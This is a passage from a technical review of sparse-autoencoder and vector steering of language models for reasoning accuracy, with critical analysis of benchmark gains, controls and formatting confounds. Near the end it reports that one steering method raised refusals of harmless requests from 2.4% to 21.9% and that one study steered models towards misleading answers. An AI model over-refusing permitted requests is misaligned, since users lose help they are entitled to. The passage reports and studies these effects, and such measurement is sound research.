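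However, Ma and colleagues tested only what activates a feature, not what amplifying it does. A feature that responds only to the word "Let" could still, when amplified, make the model write "Let" and go on to solve the problem. Ma and colleagues describe this possibility, in which steering makes a cue word more likely and the model then reasons using abilities it already had. This fits He and colleagues' view that the feature starts a mode of reasoning but does not improve it. The large gain on arithmetic is real under either account.

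The features' origin also doesn't show whether they are part of the model's reasoning or only detect words common in reasoning texts. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on a Llama model before and after it learned to reason from R1's outputs. None of their 46 features was present before this training, while 51% to 60% appeared once they used both the reasoning model and reasoning texts. They take this as evidence that the features belong to the model's reasoning. But the same training also teaches a model to write "wait" and "alternatively" far more often, so detectors for those words would probably appear at the same time.

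A feature's link to particular words need not be a drawback if the goal is only to get better answers. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses this link to select features. It keeps only those that make the keywords of a chosen reasoning strategy more likely, which removes over 99% of them. It then ranks the remaining features by how well they control the model. Steering with the selected features moved reasoning models from wrong lines of thought to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 points.

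## Steering particular reasoning steps in base and reasoning models

Solving a hard problem takes different kinds of steps, such as restating the question, calculating and checking a result, and each kind helps only at certain points. The reasoning experiments described so far pushed along a fixed direction, either at the first token or throughout the answer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gave each kind of step its own direction and used a second model to choose when to apply it. The paper steered base models, which are trained only to predict text, and compared them with reasoning models, which are trained further to write long chains of thought. In the best case, steering about 12% of tokens closed 91% of the gap between the two on MATH-500, though most of that gain came from a vector that doesn't require choosing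 when to apply it.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of steps

To catalogue the steps, Venhoff and colleagues had reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They split the answers into 430,122 sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence and trained an SAE on the averages. This SAE had only 5 to 50 features, with at most three active per sentence, so in effect it sorted sentences into groups. A language model then named each group from examples, with names such as "Problem Decomposition", "Arithmetic Computation Steps" and "Speculating answer choices". The researchers found that 10 to 20 groups were enough, by their measures of how clear and distinct the groups were.

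To check the names, a person labelled 15 groups without seeing the model's labels. Eight pairs of labels matched, six matched partly and one did not. Where they differed, the person's label tended to describe the subject matter, while the model's described the mental operation. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Both labels can fit the same sentences, so a convincing name doesn't prove that a group represents a way of thinking.

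### Training a vector for each group

Venhoff and colleagues did not steer along the SAE's decoder directions, because these capture how the reasoning model's activations vary and may have no effect on what the base model writes. They used the SAE only to label sentences, and trained a new vector in the base model for each group. For a sentence $y$ from group $c$ and the text $p$ before it, they added a vector $v$ to the residual stream about 37% of the way through the base model's layers. They then adjusted the vector to make the sentence as likely as possible:

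$$v_c = \arg\min_v \sum_{(p,\,y)} \sum_t -\log P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid p,\, y_{<t};\, v).$$

They also trained a general "bias vector" on randomly chosen answers from the reasoning model, to capture habits such as writing in the first person.

During a test, the base model generates the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. At each token, the SAE identifies the most active group in the reasoning model's activations, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model. It tries several strengths and several spans of recent tokens, then keeps the resulting next token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore influences when to steer, which vector to use and which candidate token to write.

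### How much of the gap steering closes

The share of the gap recovered is the steered model's gain over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's gain over the base model. "R1" in the table marks models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 Qwen-1.5B | 83.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% | no gap | 12.8% |
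| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | R1 Llama-8B | 37.8% | 63.4% | 83.4% | 56.1% | 21.5% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B | R1 Qwen-14B | 90.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 64.7% | 6.5% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B | R1 Qwen-32B | 92.6% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 11.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 57.9% | 12.7% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | R1 Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
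| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-14B | R1 Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% | 7.8% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-32B | R1 Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

Closing 81.8% of the gap on GSM8K means little because the gap is small. The gain is 1.8 points, or nine questions if the test had 500, as the scores suggest. The gains of 15 to 21 points on MATH-500 are much more convincing. They are also well above the 4-point difference between the two scores for the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B, which shows how much results vary between runs.

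The version published at ICML in 2026 changes the method and adds models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers. It reports recovering about 76% of the gap for those models but only about 11% for distilled ones. This makes sense if distillation can teach a model new methods, while reinforcement learning mostly builds on what the model can already do. The claim that base models already know how to reason is therefore better supported for reinforcement learning than for distillation.

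The newer results also use a weaker baseline. The reasoning models received an instruction to reason step by step, while the base and steered models received only the question. Venhoff and colleagues left out the instruction so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, not the prompt. But the instruction might have closed part of the gap between the base and reasoning models without steering.

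### How much depends on the moment

Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or scrambling them one at a time, using Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B on MATH-500.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Bias vector and random directions | 77.2% |
| Bias vector and trained vectors from randomly chosen groups | 77.8% |
| Bias vector and trained vectors chosen by the reasoning model | 84.4% |

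The bias vector alone, which pushes the model generally towards the reasoning model's way of writing, provides 13.4 of the 21.0 points gained (64%). Adding the trained vectors at random contributes one more point, and letting the reasoning model choose them contributes another 6.6 (31%). The choice of vectors therefore matters, but less than the general push. The random condition also randomizes which kind of step the model takes, so the 6.6 points are not due to timing alone.

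For some models, steering mostly used only one or two of the vectors. In the newer version, when Qwen2.5-14B worked on MATH-500 with its distilled counterpart, 82% of the steered tokens received the vector for restating the problem and 17% received the vector for remarks about the model's own thinking.

Some of the 6.6 points may also come from the reasoning model's choice of tokens. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model token by token and finds that about 8% of tokens account for most of the gap. These tend to come early, when the model is settling on an approach to the problem. A system that steers 12% of tokens and uses the reasoning model to select among the candidates could affect many of these decisions, even if the vectors added little.

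Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce the right words for hundreds of different problems, but the reasoning model supplies new information at every steered token. In a 500-token answer with 60 steered tokens, choosing among 15 vectors each time can convey up to $60 \times \log_2 15$, or about 230 bits. A better control would let the reasoning model choose among the base model's most likely tokens at the same positions, without any vectors. The run with random directions is similar to this control, but random vectors of length 1 may hardly change the candidate tokens.

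*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* gives more direct evidence that reasoning training reuses what the base model has. It identifies a direction in the base Llama-3.1-8B that makes the distilled reasoning model backtrack, or abandon a line of thought and return to an earlier point. Galichin and colleagues found that none of their 46 reasoning features existed in the SAE trained on the base model. The two findings can both be true despite the apparent conflict, because an SAE trained on ordinary text may not have a separate feature for a direction that the base model rarely uses.

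### Verbal and symbolic features in a model that already reasons

Three groups have amplified particular reasoning steps in the same reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and all report gains. A reasoning model already switches between calculating, checking and backtracking without steering, so amplifying one of these steps has less room to help than in a base model and could disrupt the others.

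Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, are a different group from the one that developed inference-time intervention. They had GPT-4.1 write two solutions to each of 100 problems, one in words and one in symbols, and ran both through the model. If $\alpha_t^{x_p}$ and $\alpha_t^{y_p}$ are feature $t$'s average activations on the two solutions to problem $p$, its score is

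$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \bigl|\alpha_t^{x_p} - \alpha_t^{y_p}\bigr|.$$

The subtraction removes features for commas and sentence breaks, which are equally active in both solutions. But it would also remove a feature for reasoning itself if the model reasons in both. The subtraction leaves features that distinguish words from formulas, such as one for numeric expressions. The researchers then steered with one of the top-scoring features at a time.

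| Model | GSM8K | MATH, levels 3 and 4 | High-school MMLU | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.33% → 62.67% | 21.46% → 21.46% | 24.81% → 27.04% | 30.20% → 32.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.67% → 85.67% | 78.11% → 79.83% | 72.96% → 76.30% | 78.60% → 83.40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.00% → 90.67% | 51.07% → 50.64% | 51.11% → 52.22% | 60.20% → 62.60% |

For the distilled model, the scores imply 24 more correct answers out of 500 on MathOAI, nine out of 270 on MMLU and four out of 233 on MATH. Only the MathOAI gain is large enough to be unlikely by chance, but the 100 problems used to find the features came from the same dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues also used the 300 GSM8K test questions to look for good features and steering strengths, and they did not compare steering with a random feature or a better prompt.

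A token limit makes the gains harder to interpret. The researchers stopped MATH answers at 2,500 tokens, although the same distilled model averaged about 3,900 tokens on MATH-500 in Galichin and colleagues' experiment. A feature that helped the model finish sooner could raise the score without improving its reasoning. They report that steering lengthened answers, but only for the quarter of questions with the shortest original answers. Those answers would probably get somewhat longer under any change to the model, because they were unusually short partly by chance.

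Their alternative method needs no SAE. It finds the directions along which the verbal and symbolic solutions differ most, and steers with one of the top ten. On the distilled model, it matched the SAE feature on GSM8K, beat it by 3.00 points on MATH and 1.85 on MMLU, and scored 0.40 points lower on MathOAI. The gains therefore don't depend on amplifying a feature that an SAE has identified. It is also unclear what the new directions amplify, because the calculation does not determine their sign, so the same direction can point towards words or towards symbols.

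### Longer reasoning is not what separates the best features

When Galichin and colleagues looked for features active near R1's ten typical reasoning words, they counted the two tokens before and three after each word as "near", and used the score

$$R_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$. The factor $H_i$ runs from 0, for a feature active near only one of the ten words, to 1, for a feature equally active near all of them. It rules out pure detectors of a single word like "wait". A feature equally active near two of the ten words has an $H_i$ of 0.30, so the first term keeps 43% of its value.

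The table shows accuracy for four of the features, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens in brackets.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| Feature 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| Feature 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
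| Feature 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning goes together with better performance, but the results for individual features don't support this well. Feature 61104, which responds to expressions of uncertainty, had the largest AIME gain and shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks. Feature 16778 made MATH-500 answers a fifth longer but raised the score by less than a point. AIME is too small to rank the features reliably, but the results don't support choosing features by how much text they add.

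### Correcting wrong answers

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues looked for features behind five reasoning strategies, including planning, backtracking and checking a result by another method. They kept a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were keywords for a strategy, which left 143 of 65,536 features in the distilled Llama and 357 in Qwen3-8B. They then steered with each remaining feature on 50 old competition problems, and GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered continuation.

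Of the candidate features, 61% could control a strategy in the distilled Llama and 52% could in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers selected the same number of features using Galichin and colleagues' score, the figures were 33% and 27%. This agrees with the AxBench studies, in which a feature's effect on the output was the better guide to steering.

Steering with the selected features also controlled strategies far more often than directly raising the keywords' scores did. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the features represent deeper concepts. But their SAEs are at the last layer, where almost no computation remains and a vector works mainly by changing the scores of possible next tokens. The vector changes scores across the whole vocabulary rather than just those of the keywords, which may be enough to explain the difference.

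The accuracy test used questions that the models had answered wrongly. The word "wait" was inserted at the end of the reasoning, and the models continued from there. A separately trained classifier chose the strategy to amplify. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became correct.

| Model | Continuation | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama | "Wait" only | 21% | 1% | 6% |
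| Distilled Llama | "Wait" and a contrast vector | 22% | 2% | 9% |
| Distilled Llama | "Wait" and an SAE feature | 33% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Wait" only | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Wait" and a contrast vector | 21% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Wait" and an SAE feature | 24% | 14% | 12% |

The 7-point improvement that Fang and colleagues report is the SAE feature's average gain over "wait" alone, measured as a share of wrong answers, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. If a model got 450 of 500 questions right, then at the distilled Llama's rates on MATH-500, steering would correct about 16 of the 50 errors, compared with about 10 for "wait" alone. That difference would add roughly one point to overall accuracy. In practice, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so the model would have to reconsider the right ones too. The experiment did not test how steering affects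 right answers, but if it spoiled just 2% of them, the model would lose nine, more than the six or so that steering gains over "wait" alone.

Fang and colleagues also subtracted features to suppress a strategy. This made it 30% less frequent and shortened the reasoning by 14%.

### Vectors trained to get right answers

The vectors so far came from features that detect a kind of reasoning or from examples of it. Reinforcement learning can instead train a vector directly for accuracy. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) added one trainable vector after every layer and left the original weights unchanged. The model attempted each training problem several times, and training adjusted the vectors to make attempts with a correct final answer more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors have about 131,000 parameters in total, compared with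 eight billion in the model. The table compares the vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same problems.

| Training and test set | Model | Before | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63% | 73.84% | 76.49% | 78.91% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26% | 79.89% | 85.41% | 86.49% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08% | 70.36% | 74.24% | 76.49% |
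| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03% | 87.22% | 85.41% | 87.22% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51% | 51.39% | 53.68% | 44.48% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73% | 65.27% | 69.35% | 70.44% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76% | 22.05% | 24.32% | 27.39% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51% | 50.81% | 50.40% | 52.39% |

The gains from the lowest starting scores are exaggerated because the grader accepted only answers inside a special box, a format that base models rarely use on their own. Venhoff and colleagues measured the same base Llama at 37.8% on GSM8K, not 1.08%, so about half of its apparent 69-point gain probably comes from presenting answers in the required format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairer test, gained 21 points on GSM8K and 18 on MATH. Its final GSM8K score of 87.22% is also about 8 points above the 79.3% that He and colleagues measured with a CoT prompt, although the two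 tests used different settings.

The vectors generalized beyond their training set. Those trained on GSM8K raised the Instruct model's MATH score to 48.51%, almost as high as vectors trained on MATH did. The same vectors were applied at every token, so they worked without anyone selecting when to steer. This fits the strong result for the bias vector in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment. A constant vector can still have different effects at different points, because it changes the next token only where the model was close to choosing another one.

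In their later study, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at a single layer, which raised accuracy for most choices of layer. The gain depended on the vector's direction. At each of two middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a second vector trained to be at right angles to the first performed worse than the first.

The trained vectors also worked in closely related models, though not reliably. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its Instruct version 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors, but transfer in the other direction gave only 38%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

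These results show that adding a vector can raise accuracy on mathematics by many points, so a feature such as those that Ma and colleagues tested in Gemma may fail because it points in the wrong direction rather than because steering cannot help. But they do not establish that any SAE feature points in a helpful direction. Sinii and colleagues interpreted their vectors by finding the closest words, which in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct included "correctness" and "precision" at layer 17 and "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. We cannot tell from these words which of the model's features a vector amplifies or which of those features account for the gain.

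Training a vector this way also requires thousands of problems with known answers, so it is more an alternative to fine-tuning than to prompting. LoRA trained on the same problems scored higher than the vectors in 13 of 16 comparisons, including those in which the test set differed from the training set.

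## Choosing features by their correlation with correct answers

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses known answers to choose among features that an SAE has already found, without training a new vector. It amplifies the features that are most active when a model answers correctly. This raised Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score by about 3 points, almost as much as fine-tuning did. But the model sometimes failed to answer with an option letter, and restricting its output to the four letters raised the score by nearly as much without steering.

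### From correlation to steering vector

Cho and colleagues give the model up to 4,000 training questions and record how active each SAE feature is while the model writes its answer, ignoring the prompt. If an answer runs to several tokens, they take each feature's highest activation. They then compute the correlation between the activations $z_i$ of feature $i$ and the correctness $y$ of the answers, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

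$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}.$$

The steering strength $c_i$ is the feature's mean activation on the correct answers, so it needs no tuning. During the test, steering adds $c_i d_i$ to the residual stream at every generated token, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction.

Suppose a feature has activations of 6, 8, 4, 0 and 2 on five answers, and only the first three answers are correct. Its correlation with correctness is 0.87, and its steering strength is 6, its mean activation on the correct answers. The method adds this amount to the activation and does not clamp the activation to it, so a feature that would otherwise be at 6 ends up at about 12.

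The simplest version, CorrSteer-S, uses only the feature with the highest correlation in the model. CorrSteer-A uses the most correlated feature from every layer except the first, for a total of 25 in Gemma-2-2B. CorrSteer-P starts with the same 25, steers with each one alone on validation questions, and keeps those that improve performance over the unsteered model. Like Arad and colleagues' output score, this test removes features that detect something about a good answer but don't help produce one. According to the *CorrSteer* (2025) project page, CorrSteer-P kept seven of the 25 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias.

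### Gains on one exam, losses on arithmetic

The table shows average accuracy for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B over five runs, or three for GSM8K. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. The contrastive vector is the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.21% | 30.40% | 3.78% | 54.44% |
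| CorrSteer-S (one feature) | 52.99% | 30.38% | 3.68% | 53.63% |
| CorrSteer-A (one per layer) | 55.48% | 30.93% | 3.74% | 40.34% |
| CorrSteer-P (pruned) | 54.70% | 30.63% | 3.80% | 53.10% |
| Contrastive vector | 55.13% | 28.01% | 3.71% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.75% | 35.32% | – | 47.00% |

Steering shows a clear benefit only on MMLU, where the contrastive vector does about as well as the SAE features. The 0.35-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning gained almost 5 points and the best steering result gained half a point, so the model could have improved much more than it did with steering. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline on GSM8K because it lowered the score by 7 points.

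CorrSteer-A averaged 40.34% on GSM8K, but its accuracy varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 24 points. Two runs at about 54% and one at about 12% would produce this mean and spread. Steering may therefore have had little effect in most runs and sharply reduced accuracy in one.

The largest gain was on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the score rose from 46.61% to 73.75%. But this score only measures whether the model refuses, as judged by a small classifier, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The project page reports a separate test of different steering strengths. In that test, the default setting raised refusals on HarmBench from 46.4% to 60.4% and refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 21.9%.

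### The side effect ratio

A gain of 3 points can come from correcting 3% of the answers, or from correcting 10% and spoiling 7%. Cho and colleagues distinguish these cases with the side effect ratio:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{answers that changed for the worse}}{\text{all answers that changed}}.$$

On MMLU, CorrSteer-A changed 879 answers and had a ratio of 0.21, so about 185 answers went from right to wrong. If the other 694 all went from wrong to right, the net gain is about 510 questions, or 3.6 points on MMLU's 14,042 test questions. Some of the 694 may instead have changed from one wrong option to another. If 200 did, the gain would be only 2.2 points. The reported average gain of 3.27 points suggests that nearly all of them went from wrong to right.

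Fine-tuning changed 2,724 answers, 1,616 for the better and 1,108 (41%) for the worse, for a net gain of 508 questions. Steering achieved almost the same gain with a third as many changes, which Cho and colleagues present as its main advantage over fine-tuning. On GSM8K, however, more than half of the changed answers got worse with every version of CorrSteer.

### Random features and shuffled answers

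Cho and colleagues ran two controls on MMLU. In one, they steered with a randomly chosen feature in each layer. In the other, they shuffled the record of which answers were correct before computing the correlations. Accuracy fell to about 6% in both. Guessing would give 25%, so most of the outputs cannot have been option letters. When the output was restricted to A, B, C and D, both controls scored about 28.6%.

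The controls show that not just any disturbance helps, but they do so much damage that they are easy to beat. Even with restricted output, random features lowered the model's score by more than 26 points, so a feature with no effect would outperform them by the same margin.

The shuffled control is also hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues found one feature with a correlation of 0.038 in one layer and none above their threshold in the others. But with 4,000 questions and about 16,000 features per layer, the best feature in each layer should reach roughly 0.06 by chance. It is also unclear how one weakly correlated feature could do as much damage as 25 random ones.

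### Better answers or better-formatted answers?

On MMLU, an answer counts as correct only if the model's single output token is the right letter. A model that starts with any other word gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. A feature can therefore correlate with correctness just by being active whenever the model is about to write a letter. Suppose the model writes a letter on 90% of questions and is right on 52% of all questions. A feature that is active on exactly those questions where the model writes a letter has a correlation of 0.35 with correctness, although it contains no information about which letter is right.

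The strongest feature Cho and colleagues found for MMLU has a correlation of 0.40 with correct answers, and its label describes input fields and value assignments in forms. Other chosen features respond to colons and semicolons in lists, XML-like data, or the options in a form. Cho and colleagues explain that Gemma-2-2B tends to write tokens other than the four answer letters, and that steering largely fixes this.

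A simpler way to fix the format is constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only among the valid letters. In one run, this raised the unsteered model's score from 52.23% to 55.39%, while CorrSteer-A reached 56.32%. Format alone could therefore account for 3.16 of the 4.09 points gained, or 77%. CorrSteer-A's average over five runs was lower, at 55.48%, which is only 0.09 points above the unsteered model's score with constrained decoding.

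A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network to choose which feature to amplify at each token. Constrained decoding alone raised the MMLU score from 51.5% to 55.19%, and the learned steering reached 55.55%, a difference of 0.36 points.

Format repair would also explain much of the low side effect ratio. An output that is not a letter is already wrong, so replacing it with a letter cannot make it worse. If the model always picks its most likely token, constrained decoding has a ratio of zero, because every answer that was already a letter stays the same.

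Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) dispute the format explanation in their conference slides on *CorrSteer*. They removed the 11 features labeled as structural, such as colons or XML, and steered with the other 14, whose labels concern subjects such as medicine, research and mathematics. MMLU accuracy was still 55.12%, which kept 2.91 of the 3.27 points (89%) gained with all 25 features. They conclude that the improvement comes from knowledge.

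The labels are not enough to support that conclusion, because they describe only what activates a feature. A feature labelled with medical terms could still make a capital letter more likely as the next token. The method also adds the same 14 directions on questions about law and astronomy, where steering towards medicine should not help. The score of 55.12% is also slightly below the 55.39% that the unsteered model scored with restricted output. Restricting the output of the model steered with only these 14 features would settle the question, since any remaining gain could not come from producing valid letters more often.

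The MMLU-Pro results come close to this test. The questions have up to ten options, which made the format problem worse, so Cho and colleagues restricted the output in their main comparison. With that restriction, CorrSteer-A gained 0.53 points. When they applied the features chosen on MMLU to MMLU-Pro without the restriction, the gain was 5.67 points. The MMLU features also added 4.91 points on BBQ's ambiguous questions, compared with 2.60 for the one-per-layer features chosen on those questions. A shared answer format is the simpler explanation for these gains, because the gain on MMLU-Pro was much smaller when the output was restricted. Cho and colleagues instead suggest that multiple-choice tests share reasoning patterns.

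A constant push can raise accuracy in another way on BBQ's ambiguous questions. These describe two people without giving enough information to tell which of them did something, so the right answer is always that it cannot be determined. CorrSteer-S corrected 658 wrong answers to these questions and made no right answers wrong. A general push towards "cannot be determined" would have this effect, because it could only move answers towards the right option. On the questions that give enough information, where the right option varies, no version gained more than 1.15 points.

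Results for Llama-3.1-8B are mixed. CorrSteer-A raised its MMLU score by only 0.30 points, correcting 299 wrong answers but making 264 correct ones wrong, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. CorrSteer-P raised its MMLU-Pro score from 32.13% to 35.08%. If the output was also restricted on MMLU-Pro, this is the paper's best evidence that steering does more than help the model format its answers validly.

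Even such a benefit could come from something other than knowledge, such as correcting a tendency to choose A too often. Unlike CorrSteer, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) screens features before steering to guard against this. It scores each feature for how much its activity depends on the correct letter, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the topic, and excludes any feature that ranks too high on one of these.

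### Why missing facts stay missing

The answers to SimpleQA questions are names, dates or places, which the model has to produce without a list of options. No version of CorrSteer changed the score by more than 0.1 points. The steering vector is the same for every question, so it cannot supply thousands of different facts. One of the features chosen for SimpleQA responds to names and titles. Amplifying it may make the model more likely to write a name, but which name still depends on what the model's weights associate with the question, and no feature contains an answer the model never learned. Cho and colleagues likewise conclude that steering changes how the model behaves without adding content, and they consider this desirable.

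A low score also leaves the method with very few correct answers for selecting features. Unsteered Llama answered only 0.43% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. In nine of its 31 steered layers, the best feature has a correlation of exactly 0.377. If a feature is active on only one training question, and the model answered that question correctly, its correlation is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of correct answers. For seven correct answers, this gives 0.377. Each of these nine features was therefore probably active on just one correct answer. One responds to volcanic activity and another to the concept of "home", so each may reflect only the subject of its one question.

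On GSM8K the unsteered model gets more than half the problems right, so the losses cannot be due to a lack of correct answers. A feature may correlate with correctness because it is active on easy problems. The chosen features include one for mathematical expressions, but also ones for prices, performance venues and forensic evidence. If problems about prices tend to be easy, a price feature will correlate with correct answers, but amplifying it does not make a hard problem easier.

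The validation test is too small to rule out many of these features. Cho and colleagues set aside 50 GSM8K problems for it, so a feature passes if the model gets a single extra problem right. They also add the vector at every token of a long solution, whether the model is setting up an equation, copying a number or stating the result. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for accuracy that helped when added at every token, so the same vector can work throughout an arithmetic solution, but correlation seems to be a poor way to find one that does.

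Choosing a different feature at each token works a little better. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, a network takes the current activation at one layer as input, chooses one of about 16,000 features to amplify, and receives a reward if the final answer is right. Cho and colleagues report that this raised GSM8K accuracy from 54.62% to 55.65%, a gain of about 14 problems. SimpleQA accuracy barely changed, from 3.78% to 4.00%.

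### Amplifying features in an image classifier

In vision, steering has raised accuracy without using any known answers. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its activation vector with vectors for the possible labels. They trained an SAE on unlabelled images, multiplied all the features active on a given image by $\gamma$, and added $\lambda$ times the resulting change to the image's vector. Each image gets its own steering direction, whereas CorrSteer uses one vector for a whole benchmark.

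Accuracy rose by 0.93 to 4.12 points on three datasets with two versions of CLIP. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, where accuracy went from 63.96% to 68.08%. Accuracy typically peaked when $\lambda\gamma$ was between 2 and 3 and fell with stronger steering. Steering more layers made accuracy fall at lower strengths. On CIFAR-100, steering the last two layers instead of one lowered accuracy to 65.72%, and steering the last three lowered it to 59.36%, below the unsteered model.

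The gains say little about individual features, because the method amplifies all active features equally. Apart from a final rescaling, the steered vector is

$$x' = x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1),$$

where $b$ is approximately the average image vector and $\epsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. With a perfect SAE the last term vanishes, and the method simply moves each image away from the average, which requires no SAE at all. With a poor one, the error grows along with the useful part. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used a single SAE for all three datasets, it reconstructed images of birds badly, and steering lowered accuracy on them by 2.95 points in one version of CLIP and 5.84 in the other.

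## The cost in accuracy of steering style and behaviour

People usually steer a model to change its manner, for instance to make it funnier or more concise, and hope its answers stay as accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Llama models. Steering towards 14 requested behaviours lowered the smaller model's score on exam questions by an average of 17.8 points and the larger one's by 12.1 points. Researchers who used other methods or weaker steering mostly found smaller losses.

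### From a request to a list of feature edits

Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises a target activation for each feature. It then returns a short list of features and values to apply to the model. None of these steps checks whether the edited model still answers questions correctly.

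Ten of the 14 requests were for everyday styles, such as concise, technical or motivational. The other four, which Sprejer and colleagues consider relevant to safety, were for persuasive, emotional, authoritative or misleading answers. The researchers drew three questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 171 in all, and asked Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B to reason in writing before choosing an option. Each model answered every question with no request, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

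| | Control | Prompt | Steering | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

The paper's headline drops in accuracy, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, compare steering with prompting. The drops are about 2 points smaller when steering is compared with the control. On the judge's scale, a coherence score of 2 means that a reader can make out some relevant ideas but may not follow the overall purpose, so a typical steered answer from the 8B model was barely readable.

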